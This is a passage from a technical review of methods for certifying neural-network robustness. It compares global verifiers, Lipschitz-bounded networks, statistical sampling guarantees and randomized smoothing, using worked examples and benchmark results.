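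If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of a variable such as e1. In this example, one half covers readings from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers readings from 0.45 to 1, so every permitted pair falls entirely within at least one half. Cutting the domain itself at 0.5 would be unsound because it would miss pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52.

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks, with limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the main results; τ is the confidence threshold.

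| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric condition | Symmetric condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | Proved for τ = 0.6 in 1.5 seconds | Proved for τ = 0.6 in 2 seconds |
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80, in two layers | 0.001 | Proved from τ = 0.9; timed out below | Proved from τ = 0.8; timed out below |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300, in six layers | 0.001 | Proved for τ = 0.7 in 1.9 hours; timed out at 0.6 | Proved for τ = 0.6 in 1.9 hours |
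| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | Proved from τ = 0.6 in under 3 seconds | Proved from τ = 0.6 in under 13 seconds |
| The same activity network | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | Proved only for τ = 0.99 | Proved from τ = 0.9; counterexample at 0.6 |

The 2024 tool proved global robustness only for the law network. It returned false counterexamples or timed out on the particle classifier, and it ran out of memory on the activity network.

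The activity network was the largest that TwoSafe was tested on, but it was also one of the easiest, and none of its proofs needed splits. The symmetric condition on ACAS Xu at τ = 0.6 needed 168,798 splits. One likely reason is depth, since errors grow from layer to layer. Another is that the activity network was trained with L1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero and has made other verification problems easier. TwoSafe might therefore fail on a network of the same size with ordinary training.

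The ACAS Xu result also covers only part of the operating range. Two inputs vary over a range of 1.0, but the other three are confined to slices 0.05 to 0.08 wide. Proving robustness over the whole range would require many more such runs. And as noted earlier, the proof may be vacuous.

The perturbations are small too. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is half a percent of the range. The proof would not cover a sensor whose error reaches 1% of its range.

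### Splitting on the difference

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, applies branch and bound to two linked copies of the network. It splits cases by whether a ReLU's input is larger in the first copy or the second, whereas ordinary branch and bound splits them by whether the ReLU is on or off.

On the example network, one such split lowers the bound from 0.3 to the true maximum of 0.2. If the second ReLU's input, x1 − x2, rises or stays the same from one copy to the other, the ReLU's output rises by no more than its input. The network's output then rises by at most twice the change in x1, or 0.2. If x1 − x2 falls or stays the same, the ReLU's output cannot rise, so the network's output rises by at most the change in x1 + x2, again 0.2.

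This kind of split determines which copy has the larger input, but not whether either ReLU is on, so some looseness can remain after SABRE has split every difference. Unlike ordinary branch and bound, SABRE is therefore incomplete and may not reach an exact answer.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem. RaVeN, an existing tool that bounds differences without splitting, solved 115, and SABRE solved 204 more. Neither tool solved the other 498 (61%). For ACAS Xu, the two tools together solved 109 of 230 problems.

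Splitting on differences worked better than splitting individual ReLUs on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was CIFAR-10, where splitting individual ReLUs solved up to 31 additional problems and SABRE solved 23. Relative to individual ReLU splitting, SABRE did worst on CIFAR-10 when ε was one brightness step (5 problems solved against 16) and best when ε was three steps (8 against 4).

The largest network had 9,518 neurons, but its domain was a small box around a single image. In the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments, each pixel could move at most 12 brightness steps out of 256 from the original image, and the two inputs could differ by at most 3 steps. This extends a local certificate to pairs of inputs near one image but does not cover other images. For ACAS Xu, Fukuda and colleagues used the benchmark's operating ranges.

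### How far the methods reach

The next table compares the five methods. They prove different properties over different domains, so it is not a ranking.

| Method | What it proves | Largest network | Domain | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Upper bound on the change in each output | 5,824 neurons, 784 inputs | Whole domain | 3.5 hours | Bound up to about 3 times the change an attack found |
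| Athavale and colleagues, 2024 | Asymmetric confidence condition | Up to 50 neurons | Whole domain | About a minute or less | Error grows with the number of classes |
| Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, VHAGaR, 2024 | Smallest margin that protects the class | 2,077 neurons, 784 inputs | Every possible image | Minutes to 3 hours per pair of classes | Wide gaps for noise on some networks |
| Athavale and colleagues, TwoSafe, 2026 | Either confidence condition | 500 ReLUs, 561 inputs | Whole domain, but only a slice for ACAS Xu | Seconds to 2 hours | Very small ε; timeouts at lower confidence |
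| Fukuda and colleagues, SABRE, 2026 | Change in one output stays within a limit | 9,518 neurons, 784 inputs | Small box around one image | Up to 10 minutes | 61% of all problems unsolved |

For the confidence conditions, TwoSafe handles networks an order of magnitude larger than earlier techniques could, as Athavale and colleagues write; the previous limit was 15 ReLUs. Their claim does not extend to global robustness in general, because Wang and colleagues had bounded the output changes of much larger networks four years earlier.

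Global robustness verifiers have also had little independent testing. Athavale and colleagues note that global robustness has no standard benchmark, so they selected networks from earlier papers. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not test the method of Wang and colleagues because its code was unavailable. Global verifiers also have not gone through a test like VNN-COMP, which exposed wrong answers from many tools, mostly on local properties. An assessor therefore has less reason to trust a claimed proof of global robustness.

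Judged by size alone, these methods can now handle some networks intended for real systems. ACAS Xu has only 300 ReLUs, yet TwoSafe needed almost two hours for one slice of its domain. The helicopter weight estimator takes 350 input numbers and the Collins bearing-life networks take 400 to 800, similar to the activity network's 561. But the helicopter and Collins networks estimate quantities, so they need a bound on the output change rather than a confidence condition, and none of the five papers tests them.

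Networks that process camera images are much further from being certified. Wang and colleagues did certify one that estimates the distance to the car ahead, but its colour images were only 24 by 48 pixels, which is 3,456 input numbers. The VGG16 image classifier takes about 150,000, and none of these five methods has produced a proof over the whole domain for a network of that size.

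## Lipschitz bounds and networks built to be robust

A Lipschitz bound can replace a search over pairs of inputs. It is any number K such that the network's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input, anywhere in the domain. Two inputs within ε of each other therefore give outputs within K·ε, whatever ε is. The smallest Lipschitz bound is the network's Lipschitz constant. The example network's constant in the L∞ norm is 2, so inputs that differ by up to 0.05 give outputs that differ by at most 0.1, the limit calculated earlier.

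For a network that estimates a quantity, a Lipschitz bound K already guarantees (ε, δ)-global robustness with δ = K·ε, but a classifier needs one more step. An engineer who knows the sensor noise ε and the error δ that the system tolerates can set K ≤ δ/ε as a design requirement and train the estimator to meet it.

### The margin certificate

Let m(x) be the margin at an input x, and suppose m has Lipschitz constant K. Moving the input by a distance r reduces the margin by at most K·r. The class can change only when the margin reaches zero, so it stays the same if the input moves by less than m(x)/K. At (0.8, 0.2), the example network's margin is 0.3, which certifies a radius of 0.15, the same as the maximal safe radius found earlier.

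With several classes, the margin is the difference between two scores, and one can fall while the other rises. If L is a Lipschitz bound on the whole score vector in the L2 norm, the margin can change at a rate of up to √2·L, so the certified radius is m(x)/(√2·L). In the L∞ norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of this research, gives the general formula.

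The review's main argument for the method is that it can certify an input with a single run of the network. Engineers compute the Lipschitz constant once, and each run supplies the margin. The verifiers described earlier can take minutes for one image. A system that needs a local check on each input could therefore use this method to certify every camera frame as it arrives.

### Multiplying the layers

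Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant, K, is NP-hard (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022, *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*). Engineers therefore use upper bounds, which are safe because overestimating K only shrinks the certified radius.

The simplest bound multiplies the layers' constants. If one layer can double a change and the next can triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. In the L∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. The example network's first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its constant is 2. ReLU never enlarges a change, so its constant is 1. The output layer adds the two results, so its constant is 2. The product is 4, and the certified radius at (0.8, 0.2) is 0.3/4 = 0.075, half the true radius.

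The product is too large because it allows for the largest change at both ReLUs at once, which cannot happen. When both inputs rise by ε, for example, x1 + x2 rises by 2ε but x1 − x2 does not change.

In the L2 norm, the product of the layers' constants for the same network equals the true constant, 2. Each layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, which is √2 here. The first layer stretches all vectors equally, so some input leaves it in the direction that the second layer stretches most.

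Multiplying an L2 Lipschitz constant by the square root of the number of inputs gives a constant that holds for L∞. With two inputs, a constant of 2 becomes 2.83 and the certified radius is 0.106, larger than the 0.075 from the L∞ product. But for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, the factor is about 55.

In deep networks, the multiplicative Lipschitz bound can be too loose to be useful. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite published overestimates that range from a factor of 100 to more than 10²⁰. In their small example, y = ReLU(1000x) is followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The bound is 1000 × 1000, or a million, but z is always zero, so the true constant is zero.

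Some of the looseness comes from mistakes. Published papers had given the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, as 1, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that it is 1/4. A bound computed with 1 is still valid, but with five sigmoid layers it is 1,024 times larger than one computed with 1/4.

### Tightening the bound with semidefinite programming

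*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a tighter method. Like the method of Wang and colleagues, it relies on the fact that a ReLU never enlarges or reverses the difference between two inputs. LipSDP writes this fact as a quadratic inequality for each neuron and searches for the weighted combination of inequalities that proves the smallest bound. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

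For the one-input network ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), multiplying the layers' L2 norms gives a Lipschitz bound of about 5.1. Neither ReLU can fall when x rises, so the second term can only offset the first, and LipSDP proves a tighter bound of 3.

The true constant is 1, because both ReLUs switch on at zero. LipSDP can't compute this value because it ignores biases. If the second term were ReLU(2x − 2), the first ReLU would be on alone between 0 and 1, and the true constant would be 3. The weights are the same in both cases, so LipSDP's bound has to cover the larger constant. Kuang and colleagues show that this kind of error can grow with layer width and compound with depth.

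The bound is also slow to compute. In Fazlyab and colleagues' tests, the variant with one multiplier per neuron took 5 seconds for one layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes, about 140 times as long, for one of 3,000. It also took 12 minutes for a network with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers, but only after they cut the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' constants, which brings back some of the looseness. Xue and colleagues later split the large constraint into smaller equivalent ones without losing accuracy. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that a newer variant, EP-LipSDP, turns the task into an eigenvalue problem and also keeps the optimal bound.

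The most precise variant from 2019, which also links pairs of neurons, is not sound, so its bound could be too low. Its supporting lemma implies that if the gap between two neurons' inputs stays the same, so does the gap between their outputs. But if the inputs go from (0, −1) to (2, 1), the gap between them stays at 1 while the gap between the ReLU outputs grows from 0 to 1. The 2026 formulation avoids this problem by using only one multiplier per neuron.

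Rescaling a network's neurons can achieve part of a semidefinite method's improvement in less time. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but alters the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. For a small digit classifier, Kuang and colleagues found that the best rescaling reduced this product from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds, while a semidefinite method reached a bound of 17.9 in almost five minutes.

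### Training with the bound built in

A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant K does not help much if the network really is steep. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Leino and colleagues made the bound part of the network itself. Their classifier abstains through an extra score for the label ⊥. If class j has the highest score, the extra score is

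s⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε),

where Kᵢ bounds how fast score i can change. This is the level that the strongest rival could reach if it rose as fast as possible while class j fell as fast as possible. The network abstains when s⊥ is above the highest ordinary score.

The example network fits this scheme if "no alarm" has a fixed score of 1.3. With ε = 0.05 and the true Lipschitz constant of 2, s⊥ is 1.4 whenever the alarm is on, so the network abstains on outputs between 1.3 and 1.4. Using the layer product of 4 instead raises s⊥ to 1.5. Counting both sides of the threshold, this looser bound alone doubles the share of evenly spread inputs on which the network abstains, from 13.5% to 27%.

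During training, ⊥ is never the right answer, so an ordinary training loss penalises every input that the network cannot certify. Training can lower this loss by enlarging the network's margins or reducing its Lipschitz bound. Leino and colleagues used the plain layer product as the bound and found it far tighter on networks trained this way than on standard ones. On handwritten digits, they reported a certified accuracy of 63% at an L2 radius of 1.58. Later work found errors in their certifier's code, which the section on deployed programs covers.

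### Orthogonal layers

Most later networks fix the constant at 1 by limiting every layer to 1. The best linear layers for this purpose are orthogonal, which means that they preserve the L2 length of every vector, as a rotation does. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the limit:

- A penalty in the training loss pushes each weight matrix W towards orthogonality. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so this alone guarantees nothing.
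- A formula converts unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal matrix. For two inputs, one such formula turns a freely chosen number into a rotation by that angle.
- The training algorithm itself moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

ReLU fits this design badly. For example, the function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has a layer product of 2 in the L2 norm although its true constant is 1. Newer networks often avoid this overestimate by using activations that sort pairs of values or take absolute values directly. Attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

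Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest models in this line of work, *LipNeXt*, with up to two billion parameters. They train orthogonal matrices with the third method and avoid convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across an image. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves length only if its grid has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead.

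### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives results from Hu and colleagues and includes BRONet, a 2025 convolutional network, for comparison. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000. All radii are in the L2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images | Model | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at a larger radius |
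|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% at 108/255 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – |
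| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | 22.4% at 1 |

Larger networks reach higher certified accuracy, but the gains are small relative to the added parameters. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with about 16 times the parameters. On full ImageNet, LipNeXt scores half a percentage point higher than BRONet at the smaller radius with 23 times the parameters, although BRONet was also trained on synthetic images.

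The radii are small for sensor noise. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, so a certificate at radius 36/255 allows all of them to change by at most 0.65 of a brightness step each. A radius of 108/255 allows 1.9 steps. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, whereas one of the networks Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two steps per number. A network trained for the L∞ norm and checked by a slow verifier therefore still does better against small changes to every number. The L2 certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, and computing it takes one run of the network, whereas the verifier can take up to 1,000 seconds.

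### The dispute over accuracy

Critics object that a global bound makes networks too smooth to be accurate. Hu and colleagues call weak results on large image sets the central criticism of the approach, and accept that earlier models underfit even CIFAR-100 and improved little when made larger. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) write in *LiST* that fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 often limits what a network can express. In one of their experiments, a network trained with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a constant of 32. They argue that where the right class changes over a short distance, a low constant forces the network's output to change too gradually, so the network stays unsure.

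A global constant also applies the steepest slope in the domain to every input, which can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. At (0.5, 0.7), the example network outputs 1.2 and the L2 distance to the boundary is 0.071. The certified radius is only 0.05, because the constant of 2 comes from the half of the domain where x1 exceeds x2.

*LipSSD* (2026) describes a Lipschitz-constrained object detector that stayed competitive with the standard detector on driving scenes and runway images but performed worse on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. Training took about twice as long. The detector does not yet come with certificates, so these results show how the constraint affects accuracy but do not guarantee robustness.

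Dividing all of a classifier's scores by their Lipschitz constant K makes the constant 1 without changing any decision or certified radius. Defenders of global bounds can therefore argue that a limit of 1 rules out none of the decisions such a classifier can make. In principle, the constants of 1 and 32 in Chiron and colleagues' experiment allow the same decisions, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the networks were trained.

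The loss is the most likely reason that Lipschitz-constrained networks are less accurate. The usual loss rewards larger margins even on inputs that the network already classifies correctly. An unconstrained network can reduce this loss by enlarging its scores, but a constrained one has to accept smaller margins on some inputs to get larger ones on others. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) attributes the problem to the temperature, a number that rescales the scores inside the loss. With a suitable temperature, a small network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but choosing the temperature for accuracy makes the certified radii smaller.

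Leino and colleagues prove a stronger result. If a classifier's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists whose global constant certifies all of them with the same classes. The second classifier's score grows with distance from the boundary at the same rate everywhere. They build this classifier from the inputs in the set, so the proof guarantees nothing about new inputs, and they concede that training may not find such a network.

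Architecture and data matter too. Kuang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six methods under bounds from 10 to 100, and all of them reached a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79%, though digits are easy to classify. For CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data adds about five points of certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without adding data, its certified accuracy fell.

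The evidence favours the view that a Lipschitz constraint does not by itself reduce a classifier's ordinary accuracy, but training for a large certified radius does. Raising LipNeXt's target radius on ImageNet from 0.14 to 1 cut its ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%, with the same architecture and size. Part of that loss may be unavoidable, since no method can certify two inputs of different classes at radius ε if they lie within 2ε of each other. The experiments do not show how much of the loss is unavoidable and how much better training could recover.

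The rescaling argument fails for networks that estimate physical quantities, because dividing a correct estimate in kilograms by K makes it wrong. If the true quantity changes five times as fast as the input, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 2 must be wrong somewhere. Before imposing K ≤ δ/ε, engineers need to check that the true quantity obeys the limit. If it does not, they need a more precise sensor or a looser tolerance, because no accurate network can meet the requirement.

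## Statistical and empirical evidence of robustness

Search-based proofs of global robustness work only on networks much smaller than ordinary image classifiers, and a network usually has to be trained specifically to have a useful Lipschitz bound. Engineers with a large, already trained network therefore have to rely mostly on running it many times. Attacks and corruption tests can refute robustness but cannot prove it. Random sampling can bound how often robustness fails. Randomized smoothing turns the network into a different classifier, whose robustness engineers can certify at one input at a time with a stated chance of error.

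### Attacks and corruption tests

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that changes the output. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, moving back inside the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. At (0.8, 0.2), PGD would lower x1 until the alarm network's output fell to 1.3. The resulting input is a genuine counterexample for any L∞ radius of 0.15 or more.

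An attack that finds no counterexample is only weak evidence that a network is robust. Suppose the alarm network rounded its output to one decimal place. A tiny change at (0.8, 0.2) would leave the output at 1.6, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would not move. It would find no counterexample at a radius of 0.2, although the input (0.6, 0.2) turns the alarm off. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

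*PROSAC* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee to attack tests. Engineers attack a sample of inputs and apply a hypothesis test, which limits the probability of declaring a network safe when the attacks would succeed on more than a chosen share of all inputs. The guarantee covers only the attacks considered, so a new attack could succeed more often.

Corruption tests use disturbances, such as noise or fog, that are not designed to fool the network. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add random noise to a test set many times and find the level that the mean squared error stays below in 95% of cases. Repeating this with increasing noise gives a robustness curve. The curve describes only that test set and that kind of noise, and the average can hide a dangerous error. For example, a single error of 100 kg among 1,000 weight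 estimates raises the mean squared error by only 10 kg², as much as an error of about 3 kg in every estimate.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a network fails on a share p of all inputs. The probability that n independent random draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If engineers see no failure, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most p once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

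For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the required number of draws, n, is 2,995, and for one in a billion it is about three billion. If one draw produces a failure, the first figure rises to about 4,740. If engineers respond to a failure by retraining the network, they need a fresh sample, because the new network has been fitted to the old sample.

Guidance for large aircraft generally limits catastrophic failures to about one per billion flight hours, which is different from a failure rate per input. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, a failure rate of one in a thousand inputs would mean an average of 108 failures an hour. Reducing this to one failure in a billion hours would require a rate of about one in 10¹⁴ inputs. Showing this would require testing more than 3 × 10¹⁴ randomly drawn inputs without a failure, which would take about 10,000 years at a thousand runs a second.

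Successive pictures resemble one another, so the 108 failures could occur in a row, leaving 3.6 seconds without a usable picture just before touchdown. For the same reason, the 2,995 pictures from 100 seconds of video are not independent samples.

The failure rate depends on what engineers count as a failure. An input is non-robust if a small disturbance would change the class the network assigns to it, even if the sensor never produces that disturbance. The rate of non-robust inputs therefore does not measure how often the network's output is wrong.

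### Sampling confident inputs

Some sampling methods, such as the one in *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, draw both the input and the perturbation at random. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) propose a hypothesis test for this kind of probabilistic robustness. These methods are better suited to assessing robustness to random noise than to deliberate attacks.

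Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, consider the worst perturbation instead. They draw inputs at random and record two numbers for each: the network's confidence, and the distance to the nearest input of a different class, which a local verifier or an attack supplies. Engineers then choose a confidence level τ and a distance r. If the sample contains no input with a confidence of at least τ and a distance below r, then

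P(distance < r, given confidence ≥ τ) < η / q.

Here η is an upper bound on the share of all inputs that are both confident and too close to another class, and q is a share of inputs known to reach confidence τ. The whole statement has a stated probability of being wrong because of an unrepresentative sample. It relaxes the asymmetric confidence condition, which must now hold for nearly all confident inputs instead of every one.

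The required sample size does not grow with the number of inputs or the size of the network, because the method uses only two numbers per draw. With η = 0.0001, q = 0.01 and a 1% chance of error, the method needs 989,534 images to guarantee that fewer than 1% of confident inputs are too close to another class. If engineers fixed τ and r in advance, about 46,000 draws without a failure would bound the joint share at η. The larger sample gives a guarantee for every pair of τ and r at once, so engineers can choose the pair after seeing the results.

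Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 classifiers of digits and small photographs. The largest had about 9.5 million parameters, and a run took 39 minutes on average after ordinary training and about five hours after adversarial training. For this network, they used PGD to measure the distance to the nearest counterexample. PGD may miss the nearest one, so the measured distance can be too large and the guarantee too optimistic. They also used a sound verifier based on bound propagation, on networks with up to 1.7 million parameters. Those runs used 31,635 images and a weaker bound of 5%.

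The guarantees held on separate test images in 211 of 230 runs. The other 19 runs (8%) were apparent violations, well above the 1% chance of error. The violations were small, with a worst reported rate of 1.7% against a bound of 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of them to particular splits of the data and count five unexplained violations in the remaining 180 runs. Because they lacked an unlimited supply of real images, they sampled by adding noise to a validation set. The excess violations may well arise because these samples only approximate the real distribution.

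### Robustness curves and scores for each class

Li and colleagues count a generated input as robust if the fraction of violations around it is at most t. They plot the share of robust inputs against t as a cumulative robustness curve. Their framework, PAC (probably approximately correct) verification, requires the estimated share to lie within a chosen error of the true share with high probability. By a standard inequality, about 18,400 sampled inputs are enough for an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence.

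A fraction as small as 10⁻¹⁵ is hard to measure around each input. Plain sampling with 100,000 perturbations per input ran for two hours and found no violations at that level. Li and colleagues therefore use multilevel splitting on some inputs. The method keeps the 10% of perturbed images closest to misclassification, makes new variants of them, and repeats. Fifteen rounds reach a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. For the other inputs, the algorithm draws only 200 perturbations, assumes the margins roughly follow a normal curve, and corrects the result with a regression fitted to the inputs measured by splitting.

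In the largest experiment, splitting measured 60 handwritten characters and the regression predicted 740. Repeated runs gave similar curves, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points at t = 10⁻⁵ and 2.8 points at t = 10⁻¹⁵, but the runs could all share the same error. A probability of 10⁻¹⁵ lies about eight standard deviations out on a normal curve, far beyond what 200 samples can check. Even if the local measurements for all 800 characters were exact, the same inequality would support an error bound no tighter than about five points. The curve is a useful estimate, but the PAC guarantee does not cover the regression.

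*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) computes a score for each class from 100 images. The score is the estimated probability that a random perturbation of up to 0.04 changes the network's confidence in that class by less than 0.07. To compute it, gRoMA runs RoMA around each correctly classified image. RoMA (Levy and Katz, 2021) was developed to estimate how often a random perturbation causes misclassification, and it fits a normal curve to sampled confidence values.

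For a network with about 800,000 parameters, the scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. Each score took less than 21 minutes to compute. Levy and colleagues used only pictures of the Airbus A320-200 for the airplane class, so its score does not describe airplanes in general.

The reported chance of an error above five percentage points is less than 0.16% for every class. This figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range for the averaged values, but the calculation uses the spread of the sample itself as the range. The local scores can in principle lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With that range and 100 images, the upper bound on the chance that the average is at least five points too high is 61%. A tolerance of five points also cannot separate classes that differ by 0.39 points, so the experiment does not establish that airplanes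 are the most robust class.

### Randomized smoothing

A guarantee about most inputs does not tell a pilot or a monitor whether the current input is one of the exceptions. Randomized smoothing does certify individual inputs. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, runs the network on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. If a noisy copy receives that class with probability p_A and the next most likely class with probability p_B, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within an L2 radius of

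R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, engineers replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is based on the network that is easiest to fool among all those that return the class with probability p_A. Its decision boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability of the class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The alarm network has such a boundary near (0.8, 0.2), where the alarm stops if x1 falls by 0.15. With σ = 0.1, about 93.3% of noisy copies raise the alarm, which corresponds to 1.5 standard deviations. R is therefore 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, exactly the distance to the boundary.

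Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate a lower limit from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. If the network gives every copy the same label, the lower limit comes from the same calculation as for 2,995 draws without a failure, and the certified radius can be at most about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies, the maximum is about 2.5σ.

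With 100,000 noisy copies of the input, lowering the chance of a wrong certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the cap on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ. Engineers generate the noise themselves, so they can draw as many samples as they need from exactly the right distribution.

Using randomized smoothing on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Certifying each image took 110 seconds. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys detail in the image. The classifier used at radius 3 therefore had an ordinary accuracy of only 44%, compared with 67% for the one used at radius 0.5. Seven years later, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, but it needed only one pass through the network per image and its certificates had no statistical error.

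The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the aircraft or car has to run that instead of the original network. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, still too slow for 30 images a second, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. When a network estimates a physical quantity, averaging its outputs can also change the estimate. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) rules out smoothing where the output has to match the original network's, as in simulations of physical systems.

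### Smoothing in high dimension

An ImageNet picture contains about 150,000 numbers, so if all of them change equally, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a brightness step in each. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove that a different kind of noise cannot solve this problem. Any noise that certifies a fixed L∞ radius for every possible network must grow with the square root of the number of inputs, until it obscures the picture. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) likewise finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice as dimension grows. Both results apply to methods that treat the network as a black box, so methods that use its weights can do better.

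Researchers disagree about how much dimension matters for the L2 norm. Cohen and colleagues argue that a higher-resolution version of an image tolerates more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of each other's information. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) finds that the upper limit on the L2 radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Its remedy is to smooth two smaller versions of the image separately, which raises the limit, but the limit still shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Redundant pixels may offset the loss for photographs, but an engineer cannot count on this for 350 distinct flight measurements.

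### Cheaper certificates

Most recent work tries to reduce the amount of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that smoothing typically needs 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input and a network trained on noisy data. They replace most of the runs with a formula that treats the network as nearly linear around the input, which makes the method up to 494 times faster on small computers. Their confidence limit covers the error from sampling the approximation, but an assessor would also need a bound on how much the approximation differs from the network. A linear approximation is least reliable when the noise is large.

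*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explicitly accepts a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. It uses a quick check, such as whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold set with a calibration sample. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs per image, while the quick check approved 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the class. The quick check guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though a perturbation has changed their class, but all of those errors could fall in one class or one kind of weather.

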